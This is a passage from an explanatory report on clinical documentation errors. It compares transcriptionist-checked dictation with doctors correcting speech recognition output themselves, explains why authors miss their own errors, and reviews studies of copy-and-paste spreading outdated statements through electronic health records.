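The comparisons in the table have a bigger problem. In the Canadian and South African studies, the transcriptionist both typed the report and gave it an extra check. Some of the gap may therefore come from software transcribing less accurately than a person, and only the rest from losing the check.

A small before-and-after study comes closer to isolating the effect of the transcriptionists' check. Momenin, Abdollahi Mofakham and colleagues (2012), in *Voice Recognition vs Transcriptionist for Radiology Reporting and Progress in Report Quality Over Time*, compared 100 chest X-ray reports from each of four periods, all by five radiologists. In the first period, transcriptionists typed the reports. In the second, speech recognition produced a draft and transcriptionists corrected it, and the error rate was slightly lower than before. In the third, the radiologists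 had been correcting the software's text themselves for three months, and the rate was about 2.5 times as high. In the fourth, two years after the software's introduction, the rate had risen further, to 1.5 times the three-month rate.

This result suggests that most of the damage came from losing the transcriptionists, since the software did no harm while they were correcting its output. The source is only a conference abstract, though, and other things in the department could have changed over those years. Most of the errors were also trivial, and only three of the 200 self-corrected reports had a major one, so the study provides little evidence about danger to patients.

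Du Toit and colleagues returned to their hospital after four years and found errors in 24.3% of speech-recognised reports, almost exactly the original rate. This casts doubt on the hope that doctors and software get better with practice. Clinically significant errors had fallen from about 10% to 6%, but that could be chance. The hospital hadn't updated the software in the meantime, so a newer version might have done better.

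Health Imaging's *Speech recognition demonstrates fewer errors than transcribed reports* describes a radiology group that had the opposite experience. Errors significant enough to require an addendum (a formal correction) occurred in 0.6% of its speech-recognised reports and 2% of its transcribed reports. If the group counted only the addenda it had issued, it missed every error that nobody noticed, and fluent errors are the most likely to go unnoticed. Even so, the result makes it hard to claim that transcription was safer everywhere.

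### What made this reader effective

Transcriptionists' most obvious advantage was the recording, though the evidence for it is mostly indirect. In *A simple error classification system* (2004), Zafar, Mamlin and colleagues had three experts look for errors, from context alone, in 104 software drafts and 44 uncorrected human transcripts. The experts needed a separate category for words and phrases whose meaning they couldn't work out. A recording would have settled many of those and exposed other errors that they had no reason to suspect from the context.

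Even without the audio, transcriptionists can catch errors that radiologists missed, at least when those errors are visible on the page. Ringler, Goss and Bartholmai report in *Syntactic and Semantic Errors in Radiology Reports Associated With Speech Recognition Software* that Mayo Clinic transcriptionists found errors in 9.7% of the reports they proofread, all of which radiologists had already corrected and signed. The transcriptionists apparently worked from the text alone.

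Editing is also the transcriptionist's job, whereas a doctor has to fit it around patients. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists reviewing speech recognition drafts for accuracy, completeness and consistency among a transcriptionist's regular duties. Du Toit and colleagues blamed carelessness and time pressure for the errors that radiologists left in their reports, which is plausible, but they didn't measure how long anyone spent editing.

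Other people check the transcriptionist's work as well. The Association for Healthcare Documentation Integrity (AHDI), the transcriptionists' professional body, sets out a scoring system in its *Health Information Management* (2025) that deducts three points for a critical error, such as one that could affect a patient's safety. The document also provides for a period when a reviewer checks everything a transcriptionist produces, and for formal counselling if she keeps repeating errors. Doctors who correct their own dictation rarely get such feedback.

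Part of a transcriptionist's skill is understanding what a doctor probably meant. Garcia, David and Chand interviewed transcriptionists about how they turn dictation into an accurate record, and concluded that the work relied on several types of skill that the speech recognition of the time lacked. Interviews can't measure how many errors those skills prevent.

The last likely advantage is that the transcriptionist has no memory of composing the sentence. A doctor who has just dictated "no metastases" knows what he said and may see the "no" even if it isn't there. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Speech recognition produces errors in breast reports*, Basma and colleagues cited a suggestion that doctors find more errors if they wait six to 24 hours before reviewing a report. Physicians in the study by Zhou and colleagues typically took about a day to sign, and their signed notes still contained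 clinically significant errors. Nobody compared them with physicians who signed at once, so the wait may or may not have helped.

No experiment has removed these advantages one at a time. The studies are good evidence that notes and reports usually had fewer errors when a transcriptionist worked on them, but we can only guess how much of that was due to the audio, the time, the training or having a second reader.

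### Cost and delay

Hospitals had financial reasons to give up transcriptionists. One radiology department was paying $475,059 a year for transcription, according to a conference report on AuntMinnie. It spent $789,599 to set up a speech recognition system and expected to recover that in a year and eight months. Houston Methodist, a Texas hospital group, reported that direct dictation had halved its transcription costs.

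These sums leave out the doctor's time. In *The Human Touch* (Roop, 2015), Susan Dooley, then president of AHDI's board, informally estimated that an hour of reviewing drafts cost $70 for a physician and $16 for a transcriptionist. At those rates, a physician is cheaper only if they finish in less than a quarter of the time. Dooley represented the people whose jobs were at stake, but researchers also found a cost in doctors' time at the private radiology practice in the table. Its radiologists took 50% longer to dictate with speech recognition, and the researchers valued the extra time at $76,250 a year.

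A hospital that stops using transcriptionists saves their wages immediately, but its physicians usually get no extra pay for the added editing. The saving is therefore easy to see in the accounts, while the extra work mostly makes doctors' days longer.

Delay is a stronger objection, because a slow report can affect care. *A systematic review of speech recognition technology in health care* includes a study of US military medical facilities, where the average wait for a radiology report fell from 15.7 hours to 4.7 at one site and from 89 hours to 19 at another. In an emergency department in the same review, a finished chart took less than four minutes with speech recognition and about 40 with a transcription service. The speech recognition charts had an average of 2.5 errors, compared with 1.2 in the transcribed charts. An emergency doctor could reasonably accept more errors to get a chart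 sooner, particularly if the patient was about to move to another ward.

The turnaround in the study by Zhou and colleagues was typically one hour, so waits of a day or more weren't inevitable. They note that contracts with transcription companies typically specify the turnaround time, so a hospital could presumably pay for a faster service.

Early software drafts made transcriptionists less productive, although they were also meant to cut the cost of transcription. *Speech Recognition as a Transcription Aid* (Mohr, Turner and colleagues, 2003) describes a randomised trial in which staff either transcribed dictations as usual or edited a software draft. Secretaries in endocrinology were only 87% as productive with the drafts, and the drop was larger among staff in psychiatry. Later back-end systems did raise productivity, according to Zhou and colleagues, presumably because the drafts needed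 fewer corrections.

### Errors transcriptionists add or cannot judge

Transcriptionists also make mistakes. Half of the 14 major errors in the transcribed breast reports were word substitutions, according to AuntMinnieEurope. In a case that ended in a patient's death, a discharge summary sent abroad for transcription listed 80 units of insulin instead of 8.

A transcriptionist also has few ways to tell whether the dictation itself is right. She may notice when a doctor calls a male patient "she" or gives an age that doesn't fit the date of birth. For *Error rates in physician dictation* (2014), Gary David, a sociologist at Bentley University, and his colleagues had 79 transcriptionists log the errors they came across in 2,391 dictation files during one working day. The transcriptionists found roughly one error for every three dictations. Roop reports that the most common critical errors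 were wrong patient names, wrong drug names and wrong doses.

The researchers deliberately picked experienced transcriptionists, so the result may not be typical. Roop also reports 153 critical errors in inpatient records produced with speech recognition and 20 in records typed by transcriptionists, but without the number of records in each group, we can't calculate error rates. The study does show that an outside reader can catch some errors even when the text matches the recording. But a transcriptionist has little chance of noticing when a doctor dictates a wrong but plausible dose. When she has a doubt, she has to leave it for the doctor to resolve, and Zhou and colleagues found signed notes that still contained blanks transcriptionists had marked.

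Some doctors think the extra check isn't worthwhile. In AuntMinnieEurope's *Voice recognition*, an informatics expert named Dugar agreed that "fresh eyes" were needed to spot mistakes but called proofreading by medical secretaries unrealistically expensive. The article adds that proofreading could delay reports by up to two days and would be unlikely to catch many drastic mistakes. Dugar had seen very few of these since 2013. In the most notable one, "20 mm" became "20 cm", and the clinician spotted it immediately. This is weak reassurance, because Dugar wouldn't have known about errors that nobody found.

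The Joint Commission (2022), by contrast, preferred editing by a third party to editing by the author, though it acknowledged that both still let errors through. It also relayed a cheaper suggestion from the documentation industry that a specialist check a random 1% of speech-recognised documents, if possible before they reach the patient's record. A hospital could use a sample of that size to learn how good its notes are and which doctors need help, but the other 99% of notes would have no second reader.

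Front-end dictation spread largely because it was cheaper and faster. *NLP to Improve Accuracy and Quality of Dictated Medical Documents* reports that it had become the main form of speech recognition at both organisations by the time Zhou's project ended in 2019. Most of the doctors who dictated there were by then correcting the software's text themselves.

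## What signing doctors miss in their own dictation

Doctors sometimes sign notes that contain obvious errors. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, 16 of the 217 signed notes (7.4%) still contained blanks that transcriptionists had flagged with question marks, and in three of those the missing word was clinically significant. The researchers found no sign that the gaps had carried over into the patients' later records, so the blanks are evidence of poor checking but not of harm.

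Some physicians may have noticed the marks and signed anyway, perhaps because they no longer remembered what they had said. But Zhou and colleagues suspected that some clinicians weren't reading their notes thoroughly, if they read them at all. Another signed note described a "grown mass" where the physician had dictated "groin mass". In front-end dictation, nobody marks the doubtful words, so the doctor has to find them.

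### How many errors get past the signer

Most counts of errors in self-corrected text come from radiology. Quint and colleagues (2008) studied 256 CT reports that radiologists at the University of Michigan had dictated to speech recognition software and corrected on their own. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists underestimate overlooked SR report errors*, most of the patients had known or suspected lung or oesophageal cancer. Leslie Quint, a radiology professor, reviewed the reports together with the scans and counted any error that could give a reader incorrect or confusing information. She found 96 in 59 reports, or 23% of the sample (the published figure is 22%). The most common were wrong words (31), nonsense phrases (19) and missing words (16).

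Most of the department's radiologists greatly underestimated how many reports contained errors. During the study, the researchers asked all 106 faculty radiologists what share of the department's reports contained transcription errors that could confuse a reader. Of the 88 who answered, 55 said 10% or less, and only eight chose the range from 20% to 30%. More than half thought their own rate was below 5%. One radiologist then checked 100 of his own reports, selected at random, and found an error rate of 25%.

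The comparison is a little unfair to the radiologists, because the survey asked about all the department's reports, while the sample contained only long, complex ones. Even so, radiologists who believe that errors are rare have less reason to reread their reports, and Quint thought this lack of awareness probably contributed to the high error rate.

Ringler and colleagues found far fewer serious errors at Mayo Clinic, though they set up their study very differently. Over 40 months, 13 transcriptionists proofread 213,977 reports that 147 radiologists had corrected and signed, and 1.9% of the reports contained what the researchers called a material error.

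| | Quint and colleagues | Ringler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 256 CT reports, mostly on cancer patients | 213,977 reports of many kinds, including X-rays |
| Who looked for errors | A radiologist who also had the scans | Transcriptionists, apparently with the text alone |
| What counted as serious | It could convey incorrect or confusing information | The transcriptionist couldn't readily work out the intended meaning |
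| Reports with a serious error | 23% | 1.9% |

The definition of an error probably matters most. Du Toit and colleagues warn of reports that mention "intracranial haemorrhage" where the radiologist meant "no intracranial haemorrhage". A transcriptionist without the recording would have no reason to mark that phrase, whereas Quint could look at the scan. The Mayo figure therefore covers mainly garbled text and leaves out an unknown number of errors that read normally.

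The kind of report matters too. At Mayo, the odds of an error were 3.7 times as high in reports on CT and other cross-sectional scans as in X-ray reports, perhaps because X-ray reports are shorter. But even if material errors were nearly four times as common in Mayo's CT reports as in its reports overall, the rate would be only about 7%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the definitions, the access to scans and real differences in how carefully the radiologists proofread, but these two studies don't show how much each contributes.

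Error rates in other audits vary just as widely. AuntMinnie's *Speech recognition technology shows double-digit error rate* describes a Philadelphia hospital with significant errors in almost one in five signed reports. In Maryland, 68% of more than 17,000 final reports contained an error of some kind, according to Health Imaging's *RSNA*. AuntMinnieEurope's *UKRC* describes an audit in which a British hospital group put its rate of major errors at 0.3%. Without a common definition of error, these figures can't show which hospital's doctors proofread best.

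### Why authors overlook their own errors

Errors that read fluently are hard for anyone to spot. Shafto (2015), in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, gave 48 adults passages of about 350 words, each with 24 planted errors, and allowed them seven minutes per passage in a soundproof room. They corrected 76% of the spelling errors and 63% of the grammar errors, but only 39% of the errors in meaning, such as "moon" for "sun". Speech recognition usually spells its wrong words correctly, so many of its errors are the kind these readers mostly missed. A doctor on a busy ward is also unlikely to have seven quiet minutes to check a passage that short.

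Missing words are nearly as hard to catch. Harris and Perfetti (2016), in *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*, had students proofread a 14-page text about Al Gore. The students found 83% of the misspellings but only 52% of the missing words. The researchers asked other students to read the text for understanding and circle any errors they noticed. Excluding the 14 students who circled nothing, this group found 34% of the missing words. A doctor who rereads a note to check its medical reasoning may read much as this second group did.

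People can look straight at an error without noticing it. Staub, Dodge and Cohen (2018), in *Failure to detect function word repetitions and omissions in reading*, tracked people's eyes as they read sentences in which "the" appeared twice in a row. Even when readers looked at both copies, they noticed the repetition only 66% of the time. Huang and Staub (2021), in *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions*, reviewed several such experiments and found that when readers miss an error, their eye movements generally show no sign that it registered. A doctor could therefore read every line of a note, miss an error, and honestly believe the note was correct.

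Expectation makes this worse. In Harris and Perfetti's experiments, students were more likely to miss a misspelling when the surrounding words made the misspelled word easy to predict. For example, 91% spotted "systim" after "cosmos", but 87% did after "solar". Speech recognition favours likely wording, so its errors may tend to fall where readers look least carefully. That is only a plausible link, because the experiments tested misspellings, not wrong words.

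Authors have the extra handicap of knowing what their text ought to say. Students who proofread their own essays 20 minutes after writing them find fewer errors than they do in an unfamiliar essay. But familiarity doesn't always hurt. Harris and Perfetti cite experiments in which people proofread a passage better after reading it beforehand, and one in which they did worse. Familiarity may hurt when readers know a text so well that they rely on memory instead of reading it, and a doctor who has just finished dictating probably knows the note that well. Du Toit and colleagues list this "recency" effect among the possible causes of errors in radiology reports, but they didn't test it.

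The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In a British study, McGurk and colleagues (2008) found errors in 4.8% of speech-recognised reports and, according to AuntMinnie, linked errors to heavy workloads, among other things. In the Maryland audit, however, a radiologist's caseload made no significant difference.

At Cork University Hospital in Ireland, radiologists signed two-thirds of the reports that contained errors between 4 p.m. and 6 p.m. Maria Twomey, who presented the audit, blamed tiredness and the rush to finish the day's work, which is plausible. But AuntMinnieEurope's *Error rate analysis proves vital to improve speech recognition* doesn't give the share of all reports signed in those two hours. If radiologists signed most of their reports then, the error rate may have been no higher than at other times.

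### How differently doctors edit

Some doctors also edit much more than others. *Asynchronous Speech Recognition Affects Physician Editing of Notes* (Lybarger, Ostendorf and colleagues, 2018) compared the software's text with the final version of 649 notes by nine physicians at two University of Washington hospitals. The physicians dictated into a portable device during ward rounds and edited the text later at a computer.

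Correcting errors was only a small part of this work. On average, physicians added 40% of the words in the final note while editing, mostly in longer passages about their assessment and plans. Some pasted in text from the patient's previous note. Edits of up to four words made up only 6% of the final text, and many just fixed punctuation. The researchers estimated that edits relevant to accuracy, such as a changed number or medical term, affected about 22 words per note, or 3% of the dictated text. The physicians were therefore looking for small errors while still writing the rest of the note, which may have made the errors harder to find.

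Two of the nine physicians wrote 60% of the notes but accounted for 87% of the words in small edits, more than four times as many per note as their colleagues. Another physician dictated whole notes and changed very little.

A physician who corrected little may have dictated clearly or may have left errors in place. Lybarger and colleagues hadn't kept the recordings, so they couldn't tell which, nor could they count the errors that physicians missed. In a separate test, two physicians read prepared notes aloud, and the software got about 5% of the words wrong. That makes a note with almost no corrections a little suspicious, although the test covered only eight notes.

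Seniority is a poor guide to who proofreads well. At Aberdeen Royal Infirmary, McGurk and colleagues found errors in 2.7% of reports by the most junior trainees, 5.2% of those by senior trainees and 3.6% of those by consultants. Du Toit and colleagues found no significant effect of seniority. But Ringler and colleagues found differences between individual radiologists that were too large to be explained by chance, so a hospital that wants to know who needs help would have to check each doctor's notes.

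### Remedies that hospitals have measured

Radiologists at Aberdeen dictated in areas that varied widely in background noise. McGurk and colleagues examined a week of their reports from May 2002 and found the lowest error rates in the quiet areas. Quiet helped more with speech recognition than with dictation for a transcriptionist. The researchers didn't assign radiologists to rooms at random, so other differences between the rooms or their users could explain the result. Noise may also have interfered with the software more than with the person checking its text. It may affect both, since Shafto cites evidence that noise makes people worse at finding errors that depend on context, though not at finding misspellings.

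**Standard phrases.** A doctor who uses ready-made text has fewer words to dictate, so the software has fewer chances to get them wrong. *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining* (Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues, 2020) tracked the words that senior radiologists in Basel changed in 78,625 reports, most of them drafted by trainees. In the findings section, the seniors changed an average of 0.2 words per report in specialties that used structured templates and 2.0 in specialties that wrote in ordinary prose.

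But the templates didn't reduce corrections to "left", "right", "one" and "none", the words that the seniors changed most often. In German, "one" and "none" are "eine" and "keine", so confusing them is much like losing a "no" in English. Standard phrases seem to remove many small errors while leaving some of the most dangerous ones. The tenfold difference may exaggerate the benefit, because some of the changes may have been stylistic and the specialties reported on different kinds of scan.

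Cincinnati Children's Hospital had a less impressive result. Hawkins, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Creation and Implementation of Department-Wide Structured Reports*, checked reports there against the recordings, so they could find errors that read fluently. AuntMinnie's *structured radiology reports reduce error rate* gives figures for 644 structured reports and 311 older ones that used simpler templates. Errors other than grammar and punctuation fell by 16%, partly because radiologists left fewer unsuitable template statements in place. But 37% of the structured reports still contained an error, and nonsense errors rose from 0.05 to 0.4 per report.

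In many teaching hospitals, a senior doctor also signs what a trainee has dictated. At Michigan, 18% of the reports with both signatures had a significant error, compared with 24% of those that faculty radiologists signed alone. In Cork, 60% of the errors were in reports that both a trainee and a consultant had read. Twomey suspected that consultants had changed the trainee's text and not proofread their own changes. But without knowing what share of all reports had two readers, we can't tell from the 60% whether the second reader made things worse.

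Six chest radiologists at the University of Chicago scored one another's reports every month and discussed the errors at section meetings. Diagnostic Imaging's *peer review impacts voice recognition errors* reports that their average score rose from 86% to 92% after the first meeting, then levelled off at 94%. The average time to finish a report rose by about an hour at first, then fell almost to its original level.

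This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, and the radiologists knew that colleagues would be marking their work. The reviewers didn't have the scans, so they could easily have missed a plausible wrong word. They also didn't separately count errors that changed a report's meaning. The scores may have improved mainly because the radiologists fixed more of the visible mistakes.

The Cork audit is weaker evidence for feedback than it first appears. Twomey and her colleagues checked 350 CT reports on cancer patients from June 2008 to December 2011. They found errors in 12% of the reports, and 3% had an error that could significantly alter a patient's care. Most of these serious errors were missing words, such as a dropped "no". Confusion between centimetres and millimetres was the second most common.

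The share of reports with errors fell from 14% in 2008 to 3% in 2011, but the radiologists only heard the results afterwards, so the audit's feedback can't have caused the fall. AuntMinnieEurope also reports that one error rate, apparently the one for serious errors, stayed constant throughout. If so, the fall was mainly in less serious errors. After hearing the results, the radiologists said they would take more care with omissions and measurements, and the department started a monthly meeting about errors. It planned to measure the error rate again in a year or two.

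Ringler and colleagues also found that errors became less common during their 40 months of audits. They suggested that regular feedback might reduce errors, but their study had no comparison group either. Momenin and colleagues found that the error rate at the hospital they studied rose during two years of self-correction, and they concluded that departments must keep monitoring the software after installing it.

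Repeated audits don't guarantee progress, however. Error rates in Aberdeen were 4.3% in 2002, 3.3% in 2004 and 4.1% in 2008, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Carry on speaking to your machines, U.K. study urges*. The article's main message is that radiologists make fewer mistakes the more they use the software, but these figures hardly support it.

### Remedies that remain suggestions

The advice to wait six to 24 hours before rereading a report has not been tested directly on doctors. The research on student essays gives it some support, because an author's memory of the exact wording should fade during the wait. But a doctor's memory of the patient fades too, which may leave the doctor unable to fill in a blank or notice that a plausible dose is wrong. Colleagues would also have to wait for the note or rely on an unchecked version.

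Reading aloud might work sooner. The Learning Scientists' *When Revising, Read Out Loud* (2022) describes an experiment in which people found far more errors reading aloud than reading silently. Each text contained only one to five errors, of kinds that spelling and grammar checkers are less likely to find, so the task was fairly similar to checking a dictated note. The participants weren't doctors checking patient notes, though. Reading aloud would also make a shared radiology room noisier, and doctors elsewhere would need somewhere private to do it.

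The British hospital group with the 0.3% rate told its radiologists to proofread every report at least once before approving it, to switch off the dictating machine as soon as somebody interrupted, and to consider templates for normal scans. The account in AuntMinnieEurope ends with a plan for another audit in summer 2017, so it gives no evidence that the instructions worked.

Some doctors instead add a line such as "dictated but not read" to a note, which leaves any errors in place. The disclaimer might prompt a careful reader to query an odd phrase, but it doesn't show that a normal-looking dose is wrong or that a "no" is missing. It is unknown whether readers become more careful after seeing it, and they could just as easily learn to ignore a line that appears on every note. The disclaimer is also hard to reconcile with the 2009 CMS guidance, which requires authors to verify that their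 entries are accurate.

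## How copy and paste spreads errors through a record

An error that a doctor misses in a dictated note may affect only that note. But when a colleague copies the text, the error appears again under a later date and perhaps another doctor's name. Copying can also make a correct sentence wrong, if the patient's condition has changed since it was written.

### From Monday to Friday

Suppose Ruth, the patient on apixaban, goes into hospital with a heavy nosebleed. Residents, doctors in specialist training, write most of her daily notes.

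| Day | What happens | What the day's note contains |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | A resident stops Ruth's apixaban because of the bleeding | "Apixaban on hold", which is true |
| Tuesday | The bleeding has stopped, and the team restarts apixaban in the morning | The same resident copies Monday's note, updates the blood pressure and leaves "Apixaban on hold" |
| Wednesday | Ruth takes apixaban | A second resident, covering the ward, copies Tuesday's note |
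| Thursday | Ruth takes apixaban | A heart specialist pastes the summary into her own note |
| Friday | Ruth goes home | A third resident finds the line in four notes by three doctors and repeats it in the discharge summary |

None of the three doctors who wrote notes after Monday checked the medication record, so their notes add nothing to what the first resident knew on Monday. The resident on Friday therefore has weaker evidence than it seems. If all three had checked, and each had an independent one in 20 chance of misreading the record, they would all be wrong only once in 8,000 times. Ruth's family doctor, who sees only the discharge summary, may tell her to stay off apixaban, and she would lose her protection against clots.

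Real notes contain very similar errors. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) describes an intensive care note with the phrase "holding quetiapine" while the patient was still receiving the drug. In a case from *Copy/Paste* (2015), a review by the US patient safety organisation ECRI, doctors copied the statement that a comatose patient was two days out of surgery into the notes every day for five and a half weeks. Another physician believed it and told the family that the operation was recent, and the family lost trust in that physician.

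Copying also spreads text that was wrong from the start. ECRI describes an emergency patient whose record listed a past "PE", which usually means pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The patient denied ever having had one. The physician searched the record and found that "PE" had originally stood for "physical exam". Somebody had put it in the medical history by mistake, and others had copied it for years.

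### Why a stale note still makes sense

A reader who checks only whether the text makes sense has no reason to question "apixaban on hold" in the notes of a patient with a nosebleed. A copied sentence usually starts as a clinician's own statement about the same patient, so the drug and the reason already fit, whereas a speech recognition error is plausible only by accident.

A copied note that was never updated can be harder to catch than one that was partly updated. ECRI gives the example of a note that reports a new fever but still contains the previous day's "afebrile, vital signs stable". A reader can see from the contradiction that something is wrong. If the doctor updates nothing, the note is consistent but describes the patient's condition on an earlier day. Checking earlier notes may only make the reader more confident, since they contain the same line.

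Neither the notes nor a recording of the day's visit would help a reader catch the error, so the reader has to check another source, such as the medication record or a scan, or ask the patient.

### How much text doctors copy

Wang and colleagues (2017) could measure copying directly because the EHR at the University of California, San Francisco, logs how each character gets into a note. They analysed 23,630 hospital progress notes, which record a patient's condition day by day, from eight months of 2016. According to the American Medical Association's *Copy, paste, repeat*, clinicians had typed only 18% of the text in a typical note and copied 46%. The system had imported the other 36% from templates or from data such as laboratory results. The team's earlier conference abstract, *How Original*, reported 50% copied and 33% imported. According to the abstract, copied text included pasted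 material such as scan results, so the 46% isn't all old narrative.

Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, searched for duplicated text in the 104 million notes that staff at the University of Pennsylvania's health system wrote from 2015 to 2020. Their software marked any run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's notes. It couldn't distinguish copied text from shared template text, and it missed paraphrased text. About 46% of the duplicated text came from a note by a different author.

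The share of duplicated text rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. These figures may exaggerate the trend, because the collection began in January 2015 and the earliest notes had little older text to match. But Grattan and colleagues, who used the EHR's own log as Wang's team had, also found an increase in an intensive care unit in Oregon. The copied share of residents' notes rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022, while the share they typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%. Senior doctors there wrote much shorter notes, and the share they copied didn't change.

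Two older studies, both summarised by ECRI, counted the notes that contained copied text rather than the amount of text copied. Hammond and colleagues (2003) searched the records of 1,479 randomly chosen patients in the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) health system. Thornton and colleagues (2013) examined the assessment and plan, the part of a note that gives the doctor's conclusions and next steps, for 135 intensive care patients.

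| Study | What counted as reused text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues | At least 40 identical words in a row in two documents | 9% of notes |
| Thornton and colleagues | At least 20% of the assessment and plan matched another document | 82% of residents' notes, 74% of senior doctors' |
| Wang and colleagues | Characters that the EHR logged as copied | 46% of text |
| Steinkamp and colleagues | At least 10 words in a row from an earlier note | 50.1% of text |
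| Grattan and colleagues | Characters that the EHR logged as copied | 50% of text in residents' notes |

The table doesn't show that copying grew fivefold after Hammond's study. The first two rows count a note once, whether one paragraph or the whole note was copied. Hammond's records also covered every kind of note from 1990 to 2002, and a 40-word minimum would miss a short line like "Apixaban on hold" if a doctor copied it alone.

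### How often copied text is wrong

Much of this copied text is harmless. Hammond and colleagues graded each instance of copying from 1 to 6, reserving the top two grades for misleading text that a person had copied and that put the patient at some or major risk. According to ECRI, 2.4% of instances received those grades. Since a record contains many notes, a larger share of patients can be affected. PSNet's *Sloppy and Paste*, a commentary on a US government patient safety site, cites high-risk copying errors in 10% of patient records, though its definition of high risk includes the risk of fraud and lawsuits. Both figures measure the potential consequences of errors.

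In *Copying and pasting of examinations within the electronic medical record*, Thielke, Hammond and Helbig searched 167,076 VA records for copied physical examinations. About 3% of examinations were copies, but a quarter of patients had at least one in their chart. The researchers classed more than half of the copies as highest risk because they came from another author or from a note at least six months old. Those are reasonable warning signs, but the researchers didn't establish that the copied findings were wrong, and a copied finding can be accurate if, for example, the patient's heart sounds were normal at both examinations.

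In a study by Grattan and colleagues, a reviewer took 173 notes that residents wrote in 2022, hid everything except the copied text and compared it with medication records, laboratory results, scan reports, orders and specialists' advice. The reviewer found 521 errors, about three per note, and 86% of the notes had at least one. One error was a copied statement that there was no new imaging, although the patient had had two X-ray studies in the previous 24 hours.

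Copying probably didn't cause all 521 errors. Most (320) were omissions, such as an antibiotic that the patient was receiving but the plan didn't mention. A doctor who types a plan from scratch can also forget a drug. Another 143 contradicted what had been done, like the line about quetiapine. The other 58 were statements that had become out of date, which the researchers called temporal errors. Only these became more common as the share of copied text rose, and the correlation was weak. Every note contained copied text, so the researchers had no uncopied notes for comparison. They also didn't study whether any of the errors affected care.

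*Comparison of accuracy of physical examination findings in initial progress notes* (Yadav, Kazanji and colleagues, 2017) compared paper notes with electronic ones, using 500 notes written before and after a Michigan hospital introduced an EHR in 2012. To know what the notes should contain, the researchers chose patients with conditions whose physical signs persist, such as an amputated leg or paralysis on one side after a stroke (Fierce Healthcare lists all five conditions). Even years later, a reviewer can tell that a note is wrong if it records normal movement in both legs of a patient who has lost one.

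*Documentation in paper records more accurate than in EHRs, study finds*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that documentation was inaccurate in 24.4% of electronic notes and 4.4% of paper ones. But 41.2% of paper notes left out the relevant findings, compared with 17.6% of electronic notes. If the two groups don't overlap, about 58% of electronic notes and 54% of paper notes got the findings right. The EHR seems to have replaced many gaps with false statements, which is worse, because a doctor who sees a gap at least knows to look. However, these were the first progress notes of each stay in a newly installed system, and the published summaries don't separate errors caused by copying from those caused by templates that fill in a normal examination.

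A note can describe an examination that never took place, whatever tool the doctor used to write it. For *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019), observers followed nine trainee emergency physicians through 180 patient visits. The observers could confirm only 53.2% of the body-system examinations that the physicians recorded. They may have missed some quick examinations, so the other 46.8% weren't necessarily all false.

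A study of diabetes care provides indirect evidence that some copied statements describe things that didn't happen. ECRI reports that Turchin and colleagues (2011) examined notes on 5,914 patients for statements that a doctor had given advice on diet, exercise or weight. Patients reached their blood sugar target sooner when their notes contained more of these statements in new wording, but copied statements made no difference. The doctors may not have given the advice that the copied statements recorded, or doctors who copy may give shorter or less useful advice.

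### Copying in missed diagnoses

In *Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings*, Singh, Giardina and colleagues (2013) connected copying more directly with patients' care. They searched 212,165 visits at a VA facility and a private health system for patients who had returned unexpectedly or been hospitalized within 14 days. Physicians then reviewed samples of these records and some from other visits, and confirmed 190 cases in which the first clinician had missed a diagnosis that the available information supported.

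The clinician had copied earlier progress notes into the visit note in 14 of these cases (7.4%), and the reviewer judged that copying mistakes had contributed to the error in five of those 14 (35.7%). Later reviews often quote the result as 2.6% of diagnostic errors, which is correct but does not show how few cases there were.

Tsou, Lehmann and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Practices for Copy and Paste in the EHR*, call this a causative link, which is too strong. One reviewer judged the contributing factors in most cases, and the paper doesn't describe the five mistakes or what happened to those patients. It also doesn't report how often clinicians copied notes at visits with a correct diagnosis. If that was also about 7%, copying may not have raised the overall risk, even if it contributed to those five errors. Some case reports describe serious injuries after doctors relied on copied text,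 but they can't show how often this happens.

### The case for copying

In a survey of 315 physicians that ECRI summarises, 71% agreed that copying and pasting made notes more likely to contain outdated information, but 82% wanted the practice to continue. Only 3% said they had made an error because copied text had confused them. That figure is weak reassurance, because a doctor misled by an outdated note may never find out.

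The best argument for copying is that it keeps important facts visible. A patient's old operations and long-term illnesses remain relevant for years, but an EHR creates a new document for each visit. Steinkamp and colleagues argue that doctors copy these facts into the latest note because few of their colleagues have time to open old ones. They illustrate the alternative with telephone notes, which contain little duplicated text but average only 42 new words each, so a reader would have to open about a dozen to find 500 words of new information.

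Singh's results give this argument some support. Failure to review earlier documentation contributed to about 15% of the diagnostic errors, far more than copying mistakes did. But copying makes notes longer, which may be one reason doctors don't read them. In *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery*, an observer asked a resident whether the note showed that a patient's feeding tube was already out. It did, but the resident had to scroll down to find that information.

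Copying can also make a note more complete and more accurate than retyping would. A doctor who retypes or dictates a list of 12 drugs can get the name or dose of any of them wrong, and speech recognition adds more errors. Most doctors who copy also make some changes. ECRI describes a study of 60 VA inpatients in which nearly 90% of the copied notes contained substantial edits, and only six of 372 were identical to the original.

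The evidence that copying saves time is weak. Staff interviewed for *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* believed it did. But Grattan and colleagues cite research from outpatient clinics in which doctors who copied more didn't finish their notes any sooner, and some finished later. Overworked doctors may both copy more and finish late, so this doesn't prove that copying wastes time.

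### Controls, and whether they reduced errors

In February 2016, a partnership convened by ECRI, with members from hospitals, professional bodies and EHR suppliers, published four recommendations. EHRs should make copied text easy to identify and its source easy to find, and hospitals should train staff and monitor copying. Tsou and colleagues explain that the group drew on 51 publications and 12 reported incidents, none of them serious, and acknowledge that evidence of direct risk to patients was sparse. They cite no experiment in which any of the four measures reduced errors, and none seems to have appeared since.

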